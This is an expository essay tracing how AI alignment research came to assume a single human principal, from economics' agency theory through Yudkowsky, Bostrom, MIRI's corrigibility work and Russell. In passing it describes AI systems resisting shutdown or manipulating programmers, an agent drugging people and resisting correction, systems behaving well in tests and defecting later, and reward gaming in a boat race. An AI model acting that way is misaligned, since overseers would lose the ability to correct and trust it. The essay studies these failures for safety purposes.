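# How AI alignment research came to assume a single human principal

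## What a principal is, and what it means to assume only one

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend or value. Much of its literature describes one AI system serving one person, called "the human", "the operator" or "the user". The systems that companies now sell usually involve more parties. One company trains a model, another builds a product on top of it, someone there writes the product's standing instructions, and a customer types the request. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on what an AI agent does, and whose interests may conflict.

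Researchers knew that the world contains more than one person. Their assumptions about everyone other than the principal, and whether they made them for convenience or out of conviction, differ from text to text. A few terms, most of them from economics, make the history easier to follow.

### Principals and agents

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines agency as a contract in which "one or more persons (the principal(s))" hire someone else to do a job for them and delegate some decisions to that person. Delegation can cause problems when the agent's interests differ from the principal's. A homeowner who hires an estate agent, for example, lets the agent decide which buyers to pursue and how long to hold out for a better price. Because the agent earns only a small percentage of the sale, they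 may prefer a quick sale to a good one.

The principal-agent problem is that when both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. Jensen and Meckling used "agency costs" to mean the total of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent may spend on guarantees of good conduct (which they called bonding), and the gap that usually remains between what the agent does and what would have served the principal best. They thought the problem was quite general, occurring in universities, unions and government bureaus as well as in companies, and noted that even writing their paper together involved such costs.

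A principal can sometimes get the most productive action from an agent whose interests conflict with its own. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which applies this body of theory to AI, describes an agent who alone knows what a project will cost to carry out. If the agent is indifferent to risk and has the money, the principal can sell the project to the agent for a lump sum. The agent then keeps all the returns, and so has an incentive to choose the most productive action. Usually no such arrangement works, and the principal has to give up some of the gains to get the agent to make an effort.

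Jensen and Meckling's definition allows for more than one principal, and economists studied that case. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, built a general model of several principals who share one agent and typically disagree about what the agent should do. Sometimes the principals choose to share an agent, as when manufacturers separately hire the same broker to sell their goods. In the US wholesale census of 1972, agents and brokers handled more than $85 billion of $695 billion in trade. In other cases, the agent already has the right to make a decision and several parties have power over the agent's rewards, as when a brand manager answers to both the marketing and the finance vice-president.

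In the model, each principal independently offers the agent a schedule of payments that depends on the outcome. The agent considers only the total on offer and picks an action that the principals cannot observe. Bernheim and Whinston proved that the principals together obtain whatever action results at the lowest possible cost, because any one of them could cancel out the others' offers and substitute a cheaper total if one existed. The action itself may still be a poor one. If the principals, acting together, could get the ideal action as cheaply as if they could observe the agent, they can also get it acting separately. Otherwise, acting separately generally leaves them with something worse than they would have chosen together.

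Economics had a theory of several principals from 1986, well before most of the AI work that borrowed its vocabulary, so it did not force anyone to assume only one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed that vocabulary in 2014 to describe both the familiar problem between a project's sponsors and its developers and a new one between the developers and their machine.

### When the agent is a machine

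Alignment has no single agreed definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definitions in use are not all compatible. It adds that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice much research uses a thinner notion, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". This wording does not specify whose intentions count.

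Older, more formal papers use the term "reward function" for a rule that gives each situation or action a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible over time. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Writing a good reward function is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. They describe the alignment problem as the difference between the reward function somebody specified and what the relevant humans value, and they include the designer, the user and others whom the system affects among those humans.

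Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the difficulty in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the principal cares about a set of features of the world, the reward function includes only some of them, and resources are limited. They derive the exact conditions under which a system that keeps optimizing such an incomplete reward function will drive the principal's overall welfare arbitrarily low. This can happen because, when resources are limited, the easiest way to increase the features the reward function includes may be to take resources from those it omits.

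A machine can conflict with its principal without having selfish interests, which weakens the analogy with employment. An employee arrives at the job already wanting things, such as money, leisure or a better job elsewhere. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says that misalignment in economics arises because agents are people with desires of their own, whereas in AI it comes entirely from the principal knowing something that the agent does not. It adds that if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it in. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) still starts from the view that an artificial agent has no inherent values, so any conflict with its principal must have another source.

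There are two qualifications. First, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that once a system starts running on a slightly wrong reward function, the system and the human each try to do well by a different measure, even at the other's expense, so something like an ordinary conflict of interest appears after all. Second, Bengio and colleagues distinguish goal misspecification, where the developer's stated objective is a poor proxy for what the developer wants, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries it over wrongly to new situations. With misgeneralisation, the system may pursue the wrong objective even if the developer wrote down exactly the right one. The 2016 claim that a correct reward function would settle the matter therefore looks too optimistic for systems that learn their objectives.

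The contrast with the usual principal-agent problem helps explain why a single human is such an attractive starting point. That problem involves two sets of interests, the principal's and the agent's. If the machine has no interests of its own and serves one person, only that person's interests remain, and the task is largely to find out what that person wants and build a machine that does it. Adding a second person brings back conflict, this time between principals.

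### Ana, Ben and the heating

For example, a home assistant sets the heating for two people, Ana and Ben, and can choose cold, mild or warm. The numbers show how much each of them values each setting.

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Mild | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Warm | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Each person's column is a reward function. An assistant that serves only Ana chooses cold, which is worth nothing to Ben. One that serves only Ben chooses warm, which is worth nothing to Ana. One that maximizes the sum chooses mild, which totals 13, compared with 10 for cold and 9 for warm. Better knowledge of Ana's preferences would not help Ben, because an assistant that learned and pursued her column perfectly would still choose cold every night.

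Adding the columns assumes that a point on Ana's scale is worth the same as a point on Ben's. If Ana's numbers were 20, 12 and 0, she would still rank the settings the same way and accept the same gambles among them, so an observer of her choices could not tell the two versions apart. Yet the sums would now be 20, 19 and 9, and the assistant would choose cold. If Ben's numbers were multiplied by four instead, and Ana's left as they were, warm would win by 36 to 34. The case for mild therefore depends entirely on the sizes of the numbers. A vote would not settle the choice either, because Ana and Ben rank the three settings in exactly opposite orders and would tie on any pair.

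Economists have known this for a long time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, citing Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, write that no coherent measure of a group's welfare can rest only on each member's own assessment of how well off they are. Somebody, they say, has to make a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and some people's values will lose out. Combining several people's preferences or judgments into one decision or objective is called aggregation. Taking the sum is one of many ways to do it, and choosing it is already a decision about how to treat Ana and Ben.

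Definitions differ on who counts as a principal. Suppose a friend is sleeping on the sofa. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, such as the businesses that build on Anthropic's platform and the users of their products. Claude should also weigh the interests of third parties in a conversation, but they are not principals, and on this usage neither is the friend. LaCroix allows a wider usage, in which anyone the system affects may be a principal. The narrower usage fits the economists' definition better because the friend has delegated nothing, but the friend's comfort is still relevant.

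### Four meanings of "one principal"

The single-principal assumption is that an AI system serves exactly one person, or one group that can be treated as one person. Authors have meant different things when writing about one principal, and not all of these meanings amount to this assumption.

In alignment research, "the principal" often means one natural person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the principal as "the user on whose behalf the agent acts". If a heating assistant obeys Ana because she installed it, Ana is its principal in this sense. This is the simplest form of the single-principal assumption, and it may be true, as when Ana lives alone.

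A single principal can be an institution instead of a person. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation by the number of humans and of AI systems. Their "single human stakeholder" can be one person or an institution so well organised and internally united that an AI system can treat it as one person. They leave open the research question of when an institution meets this condition. Bernheim and Whinston had offered a partial answer in 1986. They argued that although shareholders may disagree about their company's aims, its procedures guarantee a collective decision about what to pay the managers, so the ordinary theory with one principal applies. By that standard, Ana and Ben count as one principal if they have a settled way of deciding and send the assistant a single instruction.

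This too assumes a single principal, and the assumption needs checking. Jensen and Meckling warned that the firm "is not an individual" and that its behaviour, like a market price, results from people with conflicting objectives reaching some balance. That balance can shift. Critch and Krueger describe a team that builds a powerful AI system as a unified group, then splits over how to use it once the system works and the stakes have risen.

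In mathematical work, "the human" often stands for anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their model as a game between "a human or principal", whom they label **H**, and a robot. Casper and colleagues also use a generic human when they write that even with "one human's well-defined and fixed preferences" a slight error in the specification can have unacceptable results; they discuss disagreement between people separately. Such a model does assume a single principal, because it contains one human with one reward function. But the assumption may be there only to keep the mathematics manageable or to isolate one difficulty, so it is poor evidence of whom the researchers thought real systems should serve. It does limit where the results apply. A theorem about **H** applies to Ana or Ben individually, but it applies to them as a couple only once somebody has supplied a reward function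 for both, and the heating example showed that this step is contentious.

Finally, some writers use phrases such as "human values" or "what humanity wants", as if billions of people, many of whom disagree, had one will. LaCroix objects to this habit and argues that alignment is more a matter of reconciling diverse and sometimes conflicting human interests than of matching "AI values" to "human values" in the abstract. The objection is fair, but this loose wording does not by itself assume a single principal, since a writer who says that AI should serve humanity has at least named everyone as a beneficiary. The writer makes that assumption by giving humanity a single objective without explaining how to derive it from so many people's values.

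## Humanity as the first target, and the narrowing to a developer and its machine

Early writing about how to make powerful AI safe started from humanity as a whole rather than from one human and one machine. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes as a system that acts, on the whole, to the benefit of humanity. The word "humanity" can hide a great many disagreements. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to explain how a machine might turn what billions of people want into something it could act on.

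In 2004, Yudkowsky already thought the technical problem of building a safe AI was harder and more urgent than the question of whose wishes it should serve. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Until somebody could prevent that sort of accident, it would make no difference what the designers wanted. He called arguing about the goal "easy, fun, and distracting", and to discourage it he asked people on a mailing list to donate $10 to the institute for 48 hours of arguing about what his proposal would lead to. He still wrote at length about whose wishes an AI should serve.

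### What extrapolation does

Yudkowsky began with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means predicting what he would choose if he were better placed to choose. Yudkowsky imagined an AI doing this from a detailed model of Fred's mind, and he listed four improvements for it to apply.

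Fred might choose differently if he "knew more", such as where the diamond is, or if he "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. With another week of thought, he would find a simpler way to get what he wants. He might also choose differently if he were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. The final condition is that people had "grown up farther together", which requires the AI to model how people influence one another, because nobody forms their views alone.

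Such predictions can go wrong, and Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how much to trust them. Spread is how unpredictable the answer is. Muddle is how much the person contradicts themselves, for example by complaining whether or not they get a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are now.

The AI would do this for all of humankind, then about six billion living people. Yudkowsky left them to decide later whether to include others, such as chimpanzees.

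### What coherence requires, and what happens without it

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should act where people's extrapolated volitions cohere. He defined coherence on a matter as strong agreement between many volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on that matter, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people agree and as they care more, and it falls as more people object. Because strength and clarity count as well as numbers, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

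The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% probability that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. He wrote that this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

In the heating example, Ana and Ben may still want different temperatures however well informed they become. An AI that followed these rules would then leave the thermostat to them, though it might well act to keep the pipes from freezing, which they presumably both want. The rules are harder to apply to the 60% and the 10%, because weighing a weak wish against a strong one requires a common scale for different people's wishes. The assistant had no such scale when it added up Ana's and Ben's columns,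 and Yudkowsky did not supply one. Burden also notes that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement coherence needs, and treats the proposal as more a design philosophy than a blueprint.

Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, or on impulses that people would prefer not to have. Hostile groups want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. These are conjectures about billions of minds that nobody has modelled, and he planned for the case where they fail. Where the future depends on choices that humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open. If the predictions become too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down, rather than guess. The programmers could then try another plausible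 definition of what humanity "wants", such as extrapolating a little further. If that failed too, they should accept that humankind does not want anything in this sense, rather than force an answer.

Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky partly changed his mind, and he left both versions in the text. He now saw the procedure as a way to ask humanity what should replace it, and he worried that requiring broad agreement would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He thought a large enough improvement might require rewriting the procedure without compromise.

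Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he called this "a real possibility". He still refused to include a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He instead offered a "Last Judge", someone who would look once at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. He also considered giving each individual their own wish, but rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure can later choose an individual one, but not the reverse.

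The procedure therefore ends in a single decision for everyone. In a mailing-list post from the same period, Yudkowsky described switching on the AI as "manifesting an approximation of the collective volition of extrapolated humankind". But he proposed a method of aggregation rather than simply assuming that humanity has one will. The method was incomplete, and he allowed that it might produce no result.

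### Why the programmers get no extra vote

Yudkowsky thought it would be both unwise and unfair for the team that builds such a machine to give it their own values. He pointed out that Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and that later generations may well find some of our own habits just as shocking. Programmers who wrote their favourite principles into a machine would make their mistakes permanent too. He also thought that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

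Yudkowsky also imagined that al-Qaeda had programmers who could build such a system and honestly wanted to avoid a disaster, and he asked what one should advise them to do. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless because they would refuse. The best advice they might accept is to distrust their present selves and extrapolate the wishes of everyone, which is also the best advice they could give an atheist American programmer. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow it himself. He hoped that a project built on this basis would give people less reason to fight over who built the system first.

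The argument works only for people who think they may be wrong. It fails with someone like Dennis, another of Yudkowsky's characters, who believes he should own the world outright, and Yudkowsky set such people aside. He said he did not know whether even the careful projects would find something to fight over.

Programmers also cannot avoid having influence, because they choose how to define a volition. Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He responded by limiting what the programmers could do once the process was running. They could stop it at any time before a final point of no return, but they must not adjust it.

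### Bostrom's two agency problems

Chapter 9 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses how the sponsor of a project to build a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at practically everything, can ensure that the machine would realise the sponsor's goals. Bostrom saw two ways this could fail.

One is that the human developers may not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom called this the first principal-agent problem. It arises when the people who build an AI are not the people who commission it, mainly during development. Economists have long studied this ordinary kind of principal-agent problem. The sponsor might be anyone from a single individual to humanity as a whole. Background checks, version control and several independent monitors can help, but they cost money and slow the work down, so a project in a close race may skimp on them. Bostrom thought the resulting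 failures could be catastrophic.

The second principal-agent problem, which Bostrom also called the control problem, is that the machine may harm the interests of the project that built it. This problem arises mainly once the system is in operation, and he regarded it as unprecedented. Engineers usually learn whether to trust a technology by testing it and then releasing it gradually, but a superintelligence capable of strategic planning could behave well throughout the tests and act against its makers later. Bostrom concluded that the problem needs new techniques, and that the project must have them in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

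This division puts conflict between people among the familiar problems that standard management techniques address. Even there, the only question is whether developers are loyal to their sponsor. Neither problem covers sponsors who want different things, like the manufacturers who share a broker in Bernheim and Whinston's theory, or an outsider whom the machine will affect. In the control problem, the project is a single party with a single set of interests. Bostrom's illustrations also involve a single principal. He compared the principal to a billionaire who endows a foundation and tries to keep it to her purposes. He also listed the principal's possible loss of much of her influence as a drawback of relying on a balance of power between AIs.

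Some readers simplified the scheme further. In a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher described the control problem as whether the engineers can get the AI to pursue the goals they want it to. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes from December 2014, reduces it to "a developer wanting their AI to fulfill their wishes". That version omits the sponsor, which could have been humanity. A political scientist in the group's discussion objected to how often people there wrote "we". This reader said that politics always includes a "them", usually many sides with partly conflicting values, and that even a single country has security agencies that compete and keep secrets from each other.

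Bostrom separated the question of how to get a machine to pursue a value from the question of which value to give it, and he took them in that order. In Chapter 13, he supposed that the control problem was solved and asked what to do next. He did not want AI to serve whoever paid for it, but he also thought it reckless for anyone to pick a moral theory directly, because no theory has majority support among philosophers and so most philosophers must be wrong. He preferred to specify a procedure and let the machine work out the answer, and he examined Yudkowsky's procedure most closely.

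He liked that opponents might both accept it, since a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could each expect better-informed people to agree with them. But he also pressed the question of whom to include, which Yudkowsky had mostly left for later. He asked whether embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals or digital minds should count. He warned that if the AI acts only where living adults broadly agree, a few ungenerous people could block protection for everyone left out.

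Bostrom also argued that a sponsor who funds the first superintelligence probably does not deserve to own the result. The project would impose an enormous risk on everyone else, and the compensation it owed them would be so large that it could only take the form of a share in the benefits. Although the book thus returns to the interests of everyone, chapter 9 gave readers a way to state the control problem and work on it without first settling who the sponsor should be.

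### "Programmers", "operators" and "human interests"

MIRI's papers from this period use several different words for the people whose corrections an AI should accept. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a post of 18 October, still used the old name when it announced corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". It defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The paper itself, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), had Yudkowsky among its four authors and mostly uses "programmers". In it, a corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers, and any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

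Their formal model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Until they press the button, the agent maximizes a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which the programmers wrote as "a first stab at specifying their own goals". If they press it, the agent is scored on shutting down instead.

That score is difficult to set. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, the agent has a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button, even at some loss to itself. If shutting down is worth 50, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove that the first incentive appears when the score is too low and the second when it is too high. Making the two cases equally valuable removes both incentives in their simplest example,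 but they found no proposal that met all their requirements.

In this model "the programmers" are effectively one person, with one set of goals and one button. The model has no case in which one programmer wants to press the button and another does not. But the two proofs do not depend on whose goals the utility function describes, so they would also hold if it described everyone's.

In another example from the same paper, programmers build an agent to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans, expecting to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent instead investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, starts drugging them, and resists being turned off. The intended beneficiary is all of humanity, but the programmers have to step in. The word "programmers" tends to merge these two roles. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal also had both, since the AI was to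 serve humankind and call a programmer when it got stuck. The appearance of "programmers" in 2014 therefore does not by itself show that MIRI had stopped caring about everyone else. The wording changed partly because the institute was now writing about correction.

The programmers' power did change, though. In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, they could shut down a running system but not redirect it. A corrigible system also lets them alter it, so they could replace a goal meant for humanity with one of their own. Two things narrow this difference. The 2015 paper deals with systems whose goals may be wrong, and in 2004 Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend years adjusting the procedure before they started it. But the 2015 paper does not set a point at which the programmers must give up this power.

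The institute's technical agenda uses the widest range of terms for the target of alignment, including one about as broad as anyone has proposed. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines an aligned system as a smarter-than-human one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein add that "the interests of sentient beings" might be more careful wording than "human interests", because they would not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

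The people who fix the system's mistakes are again its "programmers". In its discussion of how a machine could learn what to value, the paper says the machine must act "according to the preferences of its operators". One of the research problems it lists is how to model "an operator", in the singular, well enough to extract that person's preferences. It suggests inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is pursuing from their behavior, as a good start. Neither paper builds its definition around a "user", the word Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose for their principal in 2021.

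In a second footnote, attached to "operators", Soares and Fallenstein consider whose preferences these should be: "Or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures, etc." They grant that this raises many philosophical concerns, but say that a solution to value learning will be necessary whichever view is right.

### How much of the question they put off

That reply is only partly convincing. A machine that cannot learn what one person values can hardly learn what eight billion people value, so work on a single operator is useful no matter whose values should count. But to learn everyone's values, the machine also needs a way to choose between people who disagree, as Ana and Ben do. Yudkowsky had at least sketched one in 2004. The agenda's statement of the value-learning problem does not include this requirement, so a researcher could solve the problem as stated without addressing the disagreement.

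Soares and Fallenstein saw the danger. They wrote that operators with total control of a superintelligence would create "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions", because so few people would hold so much power. They thought such a system should act in other people's common interest as well as on its operators' wishes, but they set the matter aside as largely philosophical. This open postponement matched the order of work that Yudkowsky had recommended ten years before, but the account of the work's eventual goal had shrunk from a long essay on how to combine everyone's wishes to a footnote and a paragraph.

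Postponing a question is harmless only if someone returns to it, and the shorter formulations could circulate without the footnotes. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as requiring an agent to follow "the instructions of a human overseer". Cooperating with the programmers' corrections has thus become following one person's instructions. Paul Christiano also narrowed the meaning of "alignment" itself, tying it to what an operator wants.

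Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, now defends deference to operators as the right design, not a stopgap. In a podcast introduction published after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Wiblin reports that Harms considers an advanced AI safe only if it has no values of its own and defers entirely to its human operators. Harms argues that any wider preferences, even ones we agree with, would become distorted as the system improved itself and could lead to a violent takeover. He may be right about safety, but whoever chooses the operators of such a machine also decides whose wishes count.

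## The standard model of AI: one objective supplied from outside

In MIRI's shutdown model, the programmers write a utility function and the agent maximizes it. Most AI researchers set up their problems the same way, whether or not they worry about superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model of AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), his textbook with Peter Norvig.

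### What Russell objects to

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model of AI as one in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". A route planner gets a goal and a cost function, and looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Russell finds the same approach in other fields. For instance, control theorists minimize cost functions, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

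So an objective can belong to a group and still fit the standard model. Russell criticizes the model because the objective is fixed and the machine treats it as correct. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from *Human Compatible* published in IEEE Spectrum, he argues that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, or foresee the harm a superhuman machine would do by pursuing the wrong one. He gives the example of social media algorithms that optimize for clicks and have learned to manipulate people's preferences. A more capable machine might also act in advance to stop anyone from interfering with its objective.

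Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want and to keep learning about it. He adds that this uncertainty matters only if the machine can find out more. Suppose Ana lives alone, and her heating assistant treats it as equally likely that she values cold, mild and warm at 10, 6 and 0, or at 0, 6 and 10. If it can learn nothing further, it may as well average the values to get 5, 6 and 5, and choose mild every night. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed objective. If it can ask her, or watch how she sets the thermostat, it can choose the temperature she values at 10 instead of the one she values at 6. An assistant that treated either set of values as certain would have no reason to ask.

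This argument works equally well with one person in the house or fifty. A machine that maximized the sum of everyone's wishes would still belong to the standard model if somebody had fixed the sum in advance, and a mistake in the sum would still be dangerous. Russell's example of an uncertain objective is medical treatment, where the relevant preferences include those of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers. He lists how to weigh several people's interests as a separate, open research problem.

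### Where the single objective comes from

The idea that a rational agent maximizes one quantity owes much to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to anyone whose preferences among gambles and guaranteed outcomes meet four conditions. They can compare any two gambles. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. And if they prefer one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion does not change that preference. If these conditions hold, every outcome can be given a number, called a utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

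Utilities describe people's choices, and nobody needs to have the numbers in their head. Ana's utilities of 10 for cold, 6 for mild and 0 for warm mean that she would be just as happy with mild for certain as with a 60% chance of cold and a 40% chance of warm. Doubling all three numbers doesn't change any such comparison, so she would make the same choices if her utilities were 20, 12 and 0.

Burden dates this picture's use in AI safety to the 2000s, when researchers began to reason about AI systems as agents that maximize expected value. He points out that people are not obviously like this, since they often act irrationally. The theorem also starts from a single set of preferences. It applies to a company or a household as well as to a person, provided the group has preferences that meet the conditions.

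Reinforcement learning usually works with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that unfolds over time. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts as follows:

- a set of states that the world can be in, with a probability for each of being the starting state
- a set of actions
- for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state
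- a discount factor, γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less
- a reward function, R, which gives each state a number.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value is the average, over everything that might happen, of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next one, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 one step from now adds 9 to the total. The task is to find the policy with the highest value.

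The definition has only one R and doesn't specify whose it is. R might be Ana's column from the heating example, or the sum of Ana's and Ben's. Designers often combine several things in R. According to *The Reward Problem*, when OpenAI trained a team of programs to play the video game Dota 2, its researchers added up several signals from the game, weighted partly by their own opinion of how much each one mattered. A designer could add up different people's reward functions in the same way. Because a policy's value is an average of sums, its value under the combined reward function would be the sum of its values for Ana and Ben, so the usual algorithms would need no changes.

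The Markov decision process allows for more than one person, but it assumes that somebody has settled any disagreement between them before the calculation begins.

Some agreements are hard to express as a reward. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to take turns, with cold one night and warm the next, but the reward depends only on tonight's setting. If one setting has a higher reward, the best policy is to choose it every night. If both have the same reward, taking turns is no better than choosing cold every night. No such reward function makes taking turns the single best policy, although a designer can fix this by including last night's setting in the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves more generally that, in some environments, no reward function can express certain tasks. It also provides algorithms that check whether one exists for a given task and environment. The problem can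 arise with one person's wishes too, but sharing arrangements seem especially prone to it, because what is fair tonight often depends on what happened before.

### Three people who cannot agree on dinner

A group may also have no single ranking to supply. Suppose Chloe, the friend on Ana and Ben's sofa, moves in, and the three let the assistant plan dinner by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
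|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
| Ben | Pasta | Soup | Curry |
| Chloe | Soup | Curry | Pasta |

Ana and Chloe prefer curry to pasta, so curry beats pasta by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer pasta to soup, so pasta beats soup by the same margin. A person with transitive preferences who preferred curry to pasta and pasta to soup would also prefer curry to soup, but the household votes for soup over curry, because Ben and Chloe prefer it.

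No reward function can represent these majorities. It would have to score curry above pasta, pasta above soup, and soup above curry. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the problem appears only when the assistant tries to treat the three people as a single person.

An assistant that obeyed every majority could keep changing its plan without ever settling on one. If it planned curry for dinner, a majority would ask it to switch to soup, another majority to switch from soup to pasta, and a third to go back to curry. Stopping after two votes does not help much, because the result then depends on the order of the votes, and whoever programs that order can choose the dinner. If the first vote is between curry and pasta, curry wins and then loses to soup. Starting with pasta against soup makes curry the final winner, and starting with soup against curry makes it pasta.

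Three people can rank three options in 216 ways between them, and only 12 of those, or one in 18, produce a cycle. When three people vote on the heating, no cycle can form if each has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it. A majority vote may therefore produce a ranking that fits into R, but a designer can't rely on this without knowing something about the people and the options.

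### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi avoided cycles by assuming that a group's preferences are as orderly as an individual's. He supposed that the members' preferences over gambles and the group's all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. From these assumptions, he proved that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, give or take a constant.

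*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi's 1955 condition linking individual and group preferences applies only when every member is indifferent. It therefore allows zero or even negative weights, and with a negative weight the group would count someone's happiness as a bad thing. If the group must also prefer an option whenever at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

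These mild assumptions exclude every rule except a sum. Suppose an assistant cares about fairness and scores each setting by how well the worse-off person does. Cold and warm each score 0, because Ben gets nothing from cold and Ana gets nothing from warm. A new setting worth 5 to Ana and 4.5 to Ben scores 4.5. A coin toss between cold and warm is also worth 5 to Ana and 4.5 to Ben on average, so both of them are indifferent between the toss and the new setting. But an assistant that maximizes its average score must give the toss a 0, because both results of the toss score 0. It therefore strongly prefers the new setting to the toss even though everyone it serves is indifferent, and Harsanyi's link forbids that.

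*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about the utility function of a "friendly AI" of the kind Yudkowsky wanted to build, recommends giving up a separate term for equality, on the grounds that the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition behind it. This conclusion is hasty. The axioms are plausible for one person partly because a person has one set of preferences to keep in order. Whether a household should behave like one person is in dispute, and Ana and Ben could reasonably reply that they like the coin toss because it gives each of them a chance.

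Even someone who accepts every assumption still has to choose the weights. If Ben's weight is fixed at 1, the sum for the original three settings favours warm when Ana's weight is below one third, mild when it is between one third and 1.75, and cold when it is above 1.75. All three choices are consistent with the theorem.

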